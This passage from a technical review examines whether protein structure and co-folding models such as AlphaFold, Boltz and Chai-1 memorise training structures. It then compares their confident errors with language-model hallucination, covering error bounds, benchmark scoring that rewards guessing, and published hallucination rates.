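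Chakravarty and colleagues then generated about 280,000 more models for seven proteins with a fold that was probably not in the training data. They found that fold for one of the seven, the closest relative of E. coli RfaH in the group. The drop from 35% to 14% is weak evidence by itself. If the true success rate were still 35%, seven independent trials would produce at most one success about 23% of the time, and these trials may not be independent because five of the seven proteins are relatives of RfaH.

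AF-cluster did produce helices for four of the five RfaH relatives, but with an average pLDDT of 50 or less. It also produced them for two other relatives that do not switch, according to experiments. Another of the seven, BCCIPα, shares about 80% of its sequence with a human protein called BCCIPβ but has a completely different structure. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 both gave it BCCIPβ's fold. This prediction may not be entirely wrong, because the experiment captured BCCIPα bound to a partner and nobody has determined its structure alone. But adding the partner to the input did not change the prediction.

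The same thing happens with proteins that are not known to switch. Cells make the signalling protein interleukin-18 with an extra 36 residues at one end and later cut them off. The uncut protein has a different structure from the trimmed one. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) reports that both AlphaFold models predict the trimmed structure for the uncut protein with high confidence. The trimmed structure was probably in the models' training data.

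For the 92 fold switchers, AlphaFold 2's confidence scores often ranked wrong structures above correct ones. About 30% of all AF-cluster models matched neither experimental fold, but among the top-ranked models the share was nearly 70%. AF-cluster found the less common fold for 18 proteins, but for only seven of these after low-confidence models were removed. Following the usual advice to keep the most confident model would therefore have discarded many correct structures.

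A model that matches neither fold could show a real intermediate shape. Chakravarty and colleagues checked this for PimA, a bacterial enzyme with two known intermediates, and found neither among about 1,400 models. Error rates also varied widely between proteins, with more than half of the confident models wrong for 41% of the fold switchers and fewer than 3% wrong for another 30%.

### Tracing a prediction to the training data

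RfaH provides the clearest evidence of recall. AlphaFold 2 makes several passes through the network, and only the first depends on the alignment alone. The first pass predicted β-strands for the end of RfaH that switches structure, but the prediction changed to helices over the next two passes. Chakravarty and colleagues took the slightly different alignments from the later passes and ran each one through the network once. Every run gave β-strands, so the helices did not come from the alignments.

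They also gave the network the sequence of that end of RfaH by itself, without the related sequences that would show which residues evolved together. All 25 models were helical. But in experiments, this piece of RfaH folds into β-strands when it is separated from the rest of the protein. The network had returned the structure from the PDB, in which the rest of the protein holds the helices in place.

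Some confident errors have causes other than recall. XCL1, a human immune protein, has one fold as a single molecule and another as a pair. AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted the paired form from the sequence alone, which suggests recall. AlphaFold 3 predicted a pair that nobody has observed and that differs from the real one by more than 16 Å. Its average pLDDT was still above 70 in the ordered regions. The predicted contacts were almost the same as those in the single molecule, except that some ran between the two copies. AlphaFold 3 seems to have applied real evolutionary evidence about the single molecule to the pair.

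Removing a structure from the training data tests recall more directly. The computational biologists Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé trained CFold, a network with the same design as AlphaFold 2, without the alternative conformations of its training proteins. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, ran CFold on eight fold switchers. For seven of them, its training data included only one of the two folds. AlphaFold 2 had found both folds for all but one of the eight.

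Schafer and Porter generated 1,300 to 4,300 structures per protein. CFold predicted only one of the seven missing folds accurately and with high confidence, that of a variant of KaiB, a protein from the circadian clock of certain bacteria. This prediction counts as accurate at a TM-score threshold of 0.6, but not at the stricter 0.8 that Bryant and Noé used. Given the same full alignment for RfaH, AlphaFold 2 confidently predicts helices, while CFold confidently predicts β-strands.

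CFold also made confident errors that AlphaFold 2 did not. For the engineered protein GB98-T25I, it gave a pLDDT of 82 to a wrong structure and 70 to the correct helical one. A larger training set may therefore help a network reject some false structures as well as recall true ones.

CFold trained on fewer structures, so it might also have learned less about folding in general. Schafer and Porter think this is unlikely. CFold had more than 50,000 training structures, and earlier work found that the AlphaFold 2 design does nearly as well with 10,000 as with its full set. That comparison used ordinary proteins, though, and fold switchers may need more data. A better test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except the alternative folds of these proteins, but that would take a lot of computing power.

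### The case for a learned energy function

Some researchers think AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate energy function, a rule for how stable any arrangement of atoms is. On this view, the network uses the alignment to find roughly the right structure, then searches nearby for a stable one. It could predict a fold that was not in its training data if the alignment contained evidence for it. A full alignment may hide the evidence for a protein's second fold because most of the sequences support the first, so running the network on a subset of the sequences could reveal the second fold.

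Some evidence supports this. Hannah Wayment-Steele and the other developers of AF-cluster found both folds in three of the six families of fold switchers they tried. Other researchers used AlphaFold 2 without an alignment to score candidate structures for 283 proteins, and could identify the accurate ones from its confidence. A separate method found evidence of both folds in the alignments for 56 of the 92 fold switchers, although AlphaFold 2 missed one of the folds in 35 of those 56.

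Chakravarty and colleagues replied that the subsets may not be supplying the information. They reproduced all of AF-cluster's KaiB predictions from single sequences, which contain no evolutionary evidence for either fold. They also repeated the scoring test on 76 fold switchers, and AlphaFold 2 scored the more stable fold higher only half the time, no better than chance.

The coin-toss result counts against an accurate energy function but not against a rough one. Two states of a protein at equilibrium occur in the ratio

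p₁ / p₂ = exp(ΔG / RT),

where ΔG is the difference in free energy between them and RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) at room temperature. A difference of only 1.4 kcal/mol makes one state ten times as common as the other. A rough energy function could easily separate a good model from a badly misfolded one, which may differ by much more than that, and still fail to rank two real folds. RfaH is harder to explain in this way, because the network's answer changed when the helical structure was missing from the training data.

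### Removing the binding site

Co-folding models face a similar question about ligands, the small molecules that bind to proteins. Such a model could place a ligand correctly by working out where it fits, or by recalling where similar ligands sit in similar proteins. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried to separate these by destroying the binding site. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division and binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP in three ways:

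- Glycine, which has almost no side chain, removes nearly everything that holds ATP in place.
- Phenylalanine, which has a bulky, water-repelling ring, fills the pocket.
- A dissimilar amino acid replaces each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

For the last of these they used the Miyata distance, which combines the differences in polarity (Δp) and volume (Δv) between two amino acids, each divided by its standard deviation:

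d = √((Δp / σₚ)² + (Δv / σᵥ)²).

Aspartic acid became tryptophan, for example, at a distance of 4.88.

Masters and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom on each version of the protein. For comparison, they used physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in the pocket.

| Residues around ATP | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
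| Unchanged | 61% | all correct or nearly so, within 0.2 to 2.2 Å |
| All glycine | 42% | all four kept ATP in the same position |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | two kept ATP fully inside the pocket; the others moved it but still favoured the pocket |
| Dissimilar | 0% | ATP stayed in the pocket, in much the same position |

Some of the predictions for the filled and dissimilar pockets had atoms of the protein and ATP overlapping, which is physically impossible.

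They repeated the three changes with AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand complexes from a standard test set. More than half of the ligand positions that were correct for the original protein stayed the same after each change. Among predictions with confidence above 80, 42% to 52% still had the ligand within 2 Å of its original position, compared with 78% for the unchanged proteins.

### What the mutation tests establish

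A co-folding model must place every atom of the ligand somewhere and has no output for "does not bind", so leaving ATP in a ruined pocket is not a prediction that it binds there. Only the confidence score can indicate doubt, which makes the results above 80 the most important ones. The share of ligands that stayed in place was largely the same at every level of confidence, whereas a score that reflected the damage would have dropped for most of these complexes.

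The glycine test is weaker evidence than it looks because the mutations made a fairly small difference. In the simulations, ATP was in the pocket 42% of the time, compared with 61% for the unchanged protein. It could still get in because it could touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocked its way. The phenylalanine and dissimilar mutations are better evidence, since ATP never bound in those simulations. But nobody made these mutant proteins in a laboratory, and some might not fold at all.

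Changing 11 of CDK2's roughly 300 residues also leaves about 96% of the sequence intact. A database search will probably return the same relatives and template structures, and Masters and colleagues think this explains much of the result. Natural proteins that similar to CDK2 would almost always bind ATP in the same place, so predicting that site is a reasonable guess from the training data. The overlapping atoms, however, are wrong wherever the ligand belongs.

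The results also do not show that the models recalled one particular structure. Masters and colleagues tested MEK1, another enzyme with an ATP pocket, bound to an inhibitor. None of the four models had trained on that complex, but three of them kept the inhibitor in place after every change. The researchers found no relationship between the number of related examples in the training data and how little the mutations changed a prediction. For MEK1 at least, the models seem to have learned a general rule that such molecules go in the ATP pocket. This is closer to an image classifier learning a shortcut than to one memorising a single image.

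The models did respond to some changes in the ligand itself. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose, one at a time, to block the hydrogen bonds that hold it in an enzyme. In simulations, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group, 6% with two and never with three or more. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually, while Boltz-1 was the slowest to respond. Chai-1 removed it after the first methyl group, which was too early. The researchers also replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partway out once it had three of these groups, but the other two models hardly moved it.

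### Runs N' Poses: accuracy and similarity to the training data

Mutated proteins are artificial, so it also helps to test co-folding models on real complexes that differ from their training data. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built the Runs N' Poses benchmark from 2,600 high-resolution complexes released after the models' training cutoff. They tested four co-folding methods, which a PREreview of their preprint lists as AlphaFold 3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

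A release date after the cutoff does not make a complex new, because laboratories often publish the same protein with slightly different ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues therefore scored each complex by its similarity to the closest one in the training data. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, writes the score as

similarity = maxₖ cₖ (½ Fₖ + ½ (1 − Pₖ)),

where k runs over the training ligands. After the test ligand and training ligand k are laid over each other, Fₖ measures how well their chemical features line up, such as charged groups and rings. Pₖ is the fraction of the test ligand's volume that sticks out of the training ligand, and cₖ is the fraction of the residues around the test ligand that also belong to the training ligand's pocket.

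If the features overlap by 0.8, 30% of the test ligand sticks out, and the pockets share 60% of their residues, the similarity is 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.35) = 0.45, or 45 on the benchmark's 0 to 100 scale. The MEK1 complex in the mutation tests scored 46. A chemically familiar ligand can still score low if it binds in a new place or a new position.

According to the trade publication IPT's *Co-Folding Models*, accuracy fell almost linearly as similarity decreased, to about 20% for the most novel ligand positions. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise ligand positions from their training data. They add in their preprint that the problem was worst for ligands that appeared in only one pocket in the training data.

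The overall average depends heavily on which complexes are in the test. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the benchmark, divides 2,073 of the complexes into eight bands by similarity. The band from 80 to 100 has 477 complexes, while the band from 0 to 20 has 76. More than half of the complexes have a similarity score of 60 or above, so a model could do well on average even if it failed on almost all unfamiliar complexes.

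A model could be less accurate on unfamiliar complexes because it memorised its training data or because it learned some chemistry, but not enough. Wrong predictions are better evidence of memorisation than falling accuracy, because recall should produce positions that resemble the training data more than the correct position does. Hasyim examined Boltz-2's predictions for three complexes from the benchmark and found a different pattern in each. In one, the prediction was correct and also close to a training example, so it could have come from recall or from learned chemistry. In another, Boltz-2 was correct about 74% of the time with a very low similarity score, which is hard to explain by recall. In the third, every predicted position was 20 to 28 Å from the correct one and several times more similar to the training data. The three complexes were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common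 each pattern is.

### New ligands and unfamiliar pockets

The best evidence against simple memorisation comes from a drug discovery project on Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions against previously unpublished crystal structures of 557 ligands, so no model could have trained on them. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of the right position, and Boltz-2 placed 52%. DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program that uses physics-based scoring, placed 41%.

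Kim and colleagues then compared each ligand with the most similar Mac1 ligand that was public before the cutoff. They used the Tanimoto coefficient, which is the number of chemical features two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Many of the new ligands scored about 0.2, roughly what two random molecules would score. AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to this similarity, and it placed some very unfamiliar ligands to within 1 Å.

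However, all 557 new ligands bind in the same pocket as the team's earlier Mac1 ligands, as many as 326 of which were public before the cutoff. The Runs N' Poses score would count that shared pocket as similarity, while the Tanimoto coefficient ignores it. The Mac1 results therefore show that these models can fit new molecules into a familiar pocket, which is a common task in drug discovery, but not how they would perform with a new pocket.

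A revised version, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, includes 551 ligands and evaluates 489 of them, excluding structures in which part of the ligand was hard to see. AlphaFold 3 placed 92% of the 489 in the right part of the pocket, compared with 80% for DOCK3.7.

AlphaFold 3 was much worse at predicting how Mac1 itself changes shape. Kim and colleagues found that some ligands twist the protein's backbone and others push open a loop. AlphaFold 3 predicted four of the 19 twisted structures and none of the 20 open ones, and it wrongly predicted a twist for eight other ligands. All the methods misplaced one flexible ligand, although AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 were confident in their predictions, with a pLDDT of 86 and an ipTM of 0.91 respectively. Part of that ligand resembles adenosine, the core of ATP, and the models predicted that part's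 interactions correctly, which may explain their confidence in the whole molecule.

*PoseX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on structures published since 2022. Its more realistic test is cross-docking, in which a method places a ligand in a protein whose available structure comes from a complex with a different ligand, as is usually the case in drug design. The table gives the share of ligands placed within 2 Å, after a short energy calculation to remove clashes. It also gives the average error for 96 proteins with pockets similar to older structures and for 13 with dissimilar ones.

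| Method | Location of the pocket supplied | Success rate | Average error, similar pockets | Average error, dissimilar pockets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurfDock (neural network for docking) | yes | 77.0% | 1.56 Å | 2.39 Å |
| AlphaFold 3 (co-folding) | no | 68.8% | 2.21 Å | 4.44 Å |
| Chai-1 (co-folding) | no | 67.0% | 2.36 Å | 5.72 Å |
| Discovery Studio (physics-based) | yes | 43.7% | 3.18 Å | 2.77 Å |
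| Glide (physics-based) | yes | 38.4% | 3.96 Å | 3.47 Å |

The neural networks performed better overall, but the co-folding models lost their advantage on unfamiliar pockets. The two physics-based programs did slightly better on those pockets than on familiar ones, so the unfamiliar pockets were probably not inherently harder. This makes it more likely that the decline in Runs N' Poses also reflects a dependence on training data.

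The comparison is not quite fair because the co-folding models had to find the pocket as well as fit the ligand into it. With the pocket's location provided, SurfDock's error rose by less than 1 Å, even though it also learned from existing structures. Much of the co-folding models' extra error may therefore come from choosing the wrong pocket. With only 13 dissimilar proteins, one or two ligands placed on the wrong side of a protein could raise the average considerably.

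*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) found many errors of this kind in predictions for G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), a large family of drug targets in cell membranes. It tested Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1, on 253 receptor complexes from families that were not in the model's training data. The top prediction placed only 37% of the ligands within 2.5 Å of the correct position. In 55 complexes, the predicted ligand was more than 5 Å from the correct site. Boltz-1x often placed ligands that bind elsewhere on the receptor in the main pocket, where most known GPCR ligands bind. These incorrect predictions consistently had an ipTM below 0.80, so their confidence was not very high.

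Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and similarity to the training data. But they measured the similarity of the receptor's sequence and of the ligand's chemistry separately, so they could have missed a dependence on familiar ligand positions. All GPCRs also share the same bundle of seven helices, and several hundred were in the training data. Most of the team works for Schrödinger, which sells Glide, and the paper recommends refining co-folding predictions with such software.

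### Learned physics in newer models

Later training data can make a new model look more capable than it is. Zhang and colleagues repeated their GPCR test with Boltz-2, whose training data included 73 of the 253 complexes. Boltz-2 was more accurate overall, but most of the improvement was on those 73. On the other 180, the two models did not differ significantly.

Developers are trying to make the training data more varied. Walters describes two approaches in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*. One is to add artificial complexes generated with physics-based methods. A team at the company Genesis has done this but has not said how it made the complexes. The other is to give models access to the thousands of crystal structures that drug companies keep private. A network of companies led by Apheris is working on this.

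In a November 2026 analysis, Hasyim tested more directly whether Boltz-2 has learned physics. Most tests examine a handful of samples, too few to show whether a model gives a rare shape a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. Hasyim took a finished run of Boltz-2's denoising, kept the early steps, changed the later noise slightly and let the model finish again, repeating this thousands of times. Hasyim biased the search towards shapes it had rarely produced, then corrected the estimated probabilities for this bias.

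Some results suggest that Boltz-2 does more than recall training structures. EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that helps build other proteins, has a compact form and an open form, and both were in the training data. Boltz-2 also produced a half-open form that was not in the training data. Calculations with one standard physics program indicated that this form is stable, although those with a second program gave weaker support. In another test, Boltz-2 moved a ligand to a different pocket of an enzyme when a second ligand occupied the first pocket. Both arrangements match crystal structures in the training data, so recall could explain that result.

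Boltz-2's probabilities were much less realistic than the shapes it predicted. Chignolin, an artificial protein of ten residues, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 leaves the folded state only 0.0025% of the time. The free-energy difference, calculated with the formula for two states at equilibrium, is about 0.1 kcal/mol in the experiment and 6 kcal/mol in the model. EF-Tu is open when it binds the molecule GDP, but Boltz-2 gave structures near that form a probability of 0.0009%. Hasyim calculated the energy of the open structures and found them about as stable as the compact ones.

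Boltz-2 thus seems to have learned which shapes are possible but not how common they are. A user who draws five or ten samples will nearly always get the dominant shape, whether or not it is right for the conditions, and could mistake the close agreement between samples for certainty.

Hasyim also found a possible trace of the training data in Boltz-2's predictions for the MEK1 complex from the mutation tests. This complex was in Boltz-2's training set, and the model reproduced the inhibitor's crystal position 92% of the time. In most of the other predictions, a ring at one end of the inhibitor had turned so that a polar group pointed in a different direction. Energy calculations did not support this position. But two-thirds of the MEK1 structures with ATP-like molecules have a polar group in the same spot, so the model may have mixed the two kinds of ligand.

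More data may not be enough to correct these probabilities. *Boltz-1 as a force field* (2026) finds that Boltz-1's design is poor at learning the energy of an arrangement of atoms. The paper attributes this partly to how the network represents distances between atoms in its attention layers, which determine how strongly each atom influences the others. Simple changes to that representation significantly improved how well the network learned energy.

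## How these errors differ from the hallucinations of language models

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, draws samples as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 do, but its samples are text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text and the network runs again. The probability of a passage of tokens w₁ to wₙ is therefore

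p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

An early error in a language model's output changes the probability of every later token. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. DeepSeek's chatbot invented a title and gave its source as Harvard in 2005. Once the first words of a false title are in the text, the most likely next tokens are ones that complete it, and a plausible university and year follow. Researchers call this snowballing. Training does little to prepare a model for it, because during pretraining the preceding tokens come from real documents and not from the model's own mistakes.

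The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. A model with no information about a date might spread its probability evenly over the year, at about 0.3% per day. A classifier with 365 classes would report that 0.3% along with its answer, whereas a chatbot's reply contains only the date.

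### Outputs, confidence and truth

| | Image classifier | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | fixed list of labels | atomic coordinates | atomic coordinates | any text |
| Source of the answer | direct computation | direct computation | sampling | sampling |
| Can it decline? | no | no | no | yes, in words |
| Confidence | softmax value | trained score | trained score | wording, which may not track probability |
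| Standard of truth | agreed label | experimental structure | experimental structure | varies with the question |

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its makers can name every possible wrong answer in advance. A protein structure predictor outputs coordinates, and its errors range from a fraction of an ångström to a completely different fold. A language model writes open-ended text, so it can invent a book or a court case, and one reply can mix several falsehoods with true statements. Kalai and colleagues count a biography with a single false detail as an error, though they accept that counting the false details would be more natural.

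Sampling also lets a language model return an answer to which it assigns a low probability. A classifier that assigns 60% to "dog" and 40% to "fox" always returns "dog", but a language model with the same probabilities, sampled without adjustment, returns "fox" 40% of the time.

A softmax classifier has to choose a label, and AlphaFold has to place every atom. A language model can output "I don't know" like any other text, and training determines how likely it is to do so. Its developers can therefore change how often it guesses without redesigning the network.

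Language models compute probabilities for wordings, not for claims. If a model gives 30% to each of three phrasings of the same fact, each phrasing looks doubtful even though the fact's total probability is 90%. Chatbot users rarely see these numbers and have to judge from the prose, where "30 September" sounds more certain than "sometime in autumn" even if the date is a guess. AlphaFold's pLDDT, by contrast, comes from training on measured errors.

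The correct answer is clearest for images, although some test-set labels are wrong. For proteins, an experimental structure is a good standard under the conditions of the experiment, but the same protein may have a different shape under other conditions. The correct answer is less clear for text because it can depend on something the question does not state. For example, if a user asks about phones but means landlines, an answer about mobile phones is wrong.

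Some theories avoid the problem by defining truth in terms of the training data. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. Under the same rule, every correctly predicted protein fold missing from the Protein Data Bank would count as a hallucination.

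### Why training on true text still produces false statements

In their newer argument, Kalai and colleagues discuss pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, separately from the later training and testing that turn it into a chatbot. For pretraining, they compare generating statements with the seemingly easier task of judging them.

Take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now set up a yes/no test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test: count its answer as "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If it gets a share err_IIV of the items wrong, the probability err that it generates an error is at least

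err ≥ 2 err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of training statements that score above the threshold and the share of the model's own statements that do.

The bound follows from counting the two kinds of mistake on the test. If the model accepts a share f of the errors and rejects a share r of the valid items, then err_IIV = (f + r)/2.

- Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, and there are f × |E| of them, so the model generates one of these errors with a probability of at least f.
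- A share r of the training statements scores below the threshold, so the model's own output falls below it with a probability of at least r − δ. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest must be errors.

Adding the two gives the bound. The proof does not depend on the model producing one token at a time. Snowballing can add errors, but the same bound would apply to a model that generated whole documents at once.

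The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real data to make models err more often. The bound is also useful only if errors far outnumber valid statements and δ is small. They argue that pretraining keeps δ small because, if δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the training penalty, and training usually finds improvements that simple.

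When the model answers questions, |V|/|E| is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so this term is about 0.5%. A model with a δ of 2% that fails 20% of the yes/no test would then give false answers at least 37% of the time.

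Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound based on the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, sr:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. Facts that appear once matter because their share estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of 100 million examples are one-off birthdays and δ is zero, the model errs at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the same formula guarantees just 8%.

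Hallucination is avoidable despite these bounds. A system that looked up answers in a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Pretraining does not lead to such a system because the system would imitate its training text poorly and have a large δ.

### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

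They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess now earns

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if q is above t. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and a guess that is 60% likely to be right gains 0.2 points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and the same guess loses three.

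The incentive is real, but the paper does not measure how much guessing it causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. The paper reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Those results fit the argument, although reinforcement learning also changes much else about a model.

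### What carries over to images and proteins

The bound on errors applies to classifiers in a simpler form. If every question has exactly one right answer among C or more options and the model cannot decline, Kalai and colleagues show that

err ≥ 2 (1 − 1/C) × opt,

where opt is the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could reach on the yes/no test. With three classes and an opt of 15%, a classifier mislabels at least 20% of its images.

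One reason for a high opt is that the model cannot use the information it needs. Language models of the 1980s predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so such a model gets the same input for both. If both are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. AlphaFold 2 has a similar problem with the fold-switching protein RfaH, because any single structure it predicts must be wrong for one of the protein's two states.

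But the bound concerns how often a model is wrong, not how confident it is. A classifier that cannot tell dogs from foxes could give each 50% and be perfectly calibrated. A pretrained language model that is equally uncertain also has calibrated probabilities, but it samples from them and so produces false statements. A calibrated language model will therefore make errors, whereas frequent errors at 99% confidence are a sign that a classifier is badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues' argument cannot explain why a network gives 99.9% to scaled-up noise, or why AlphaFold 2 gives a scrambled repeat a pLDDT above 90.

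The bound also assumes that a valid answer exists, but a classifier that can only answer dog, fox or cat has no valid answer for a picture of a kettle. The version for arbitrary facts fits proteins poorly, since folds follow physical rules and related proteins tend to have similar folds. The bound is harder to apply to AlphaFold 3. The general argument covers any model that learns a distribution, but δ is expected to be small because of the cross-entropy penalty, and AlphaFold 3's structure module learns by removing noise from coordinates. Some of its training structures were also predictions from an earlier model, so not all of them were correct.

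The argument that tests reward guessing applies much less to these models. Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet also gives no credit for "unknown", but a softmax classifier would have to pick a class under any scoring rule. AlphaFold's confidence head learns to match measured accuracy, so its training penalises scores that are too high as well as those that are too low. Object detectors can decline to answer by drawing no box, and mean average precision already penalises false boxes.

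### How often current language models guess

Some tests of language models now penalise wrong answers. One is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions, written by an automated system, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no search tools and were instructed to answer only if confident. Another model graded each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). For example, the correct answer to a question about the energy content of coal coke was 24.8; "25" was graded partially correct and "28.0" incorrect.

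The test's "hallucination rate" is

i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. It leaves out correct answers, so it is not the share of all the model's answers that are false. A separate net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, reflects both knowledge and restraint.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions. The table combines its results with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published rates and net scores.

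| Model and effort setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | about 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | not stated | 55% | not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | not stated | 59% | not stated |

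Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and has fewer left to guess on. It also has the highest net score of any model tested. How far to trust a model's definite answers depends on the share of them that are wrong. Excluding partial answers, this share is about 13% for Claude Fable 5.2, 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All these figures are for hard questions without web search, so everyday error rates are probably lower.

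The rate can change quickly between models from one company. In September 2026, on the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy also rose by four points, so OpenAI reduced guessing without giving up correct answers. On the new questions, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

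A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. That model's net score would also be zero, and Jackson and colleagues calculated that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

Artificial Analysis now gives the rate a weight of 5% in its overall ranking of models, and accuracy on the same questions a weight of 10%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. For a model that gets 60% right and none wrong, one more correct answer adds 0.10 units to the ranking score and one more wrong answer subtracts 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it is more than about 56% likely to be right.

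The formula would always give 100% for an ordinary image classifier, because it cannot decline and so gives a wrong answer to every question it does not get right. A classifier that was 99% accurate would have the same rate as one that was 50% accurate. The measure becomes useful only with a way to decline, such as treating every AlphaFold residue with a pLDDT below 70 as "I don't know". Artificial Analysis has similarly included an option to decline in multiple-choice questions for models that choose from fixed answers.

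### AlphaFold 3 as an intermediate case

AlphaFold 3 generates a structure in steps, each starting from the result of the previous one, much as a language model generates a sentence. But each denoising step can move every atom, whereas an ordinary language model cannot change a token it has already generated and can only add a correction later.

AlphaFold 3's confidence head rates the finished structure and usually gives a false helix in a disordered region a low confidence score (pLDDT). Chatbots don't normally rate their answers this way. If DeepSeek-V3 did, it would print "3 July" with a note that the date was probably wrong.

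AlphaFold 3 therefore makes a confident error only when the sampler draws a wrong structure and the confidence head scores it too highly. These two failures are not independent, because both parts rely on the same main network. In the tests by Masters and colleagues, the confidence score did little to flag the ruined binding sites.

### Whether to use one word

Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as a special case of the errors researchers have studied in classifiers for decades, with causes such as weak models, unfamiliar inputs and false training data. Rathkopf's definition of hallucination covers only generative models, so a classifier that labels a kettle "dog" makes an error but does not hallucinate.

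Explaining all these errors in the same way is useful for finding causes, because unfamiliar inputs and wrong labels affect images, proteins and text alike. It is less useful for choosing a remedy. Giving credit for "I don't know" can change a chatbot's behaviour, but it has no effect on a classifier that cannot give that answer.

The word "hallucination" is most misleading when it is attached to a number. Gopalan and Narayanan's 22% for AlphaFold 3 is a share of all the residues they scored, while the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is a share of only the questions it did not get right. The two figures therefore can't be used to judge whether a protein structure from AlphaFold 3 is more trustworthy than an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra.

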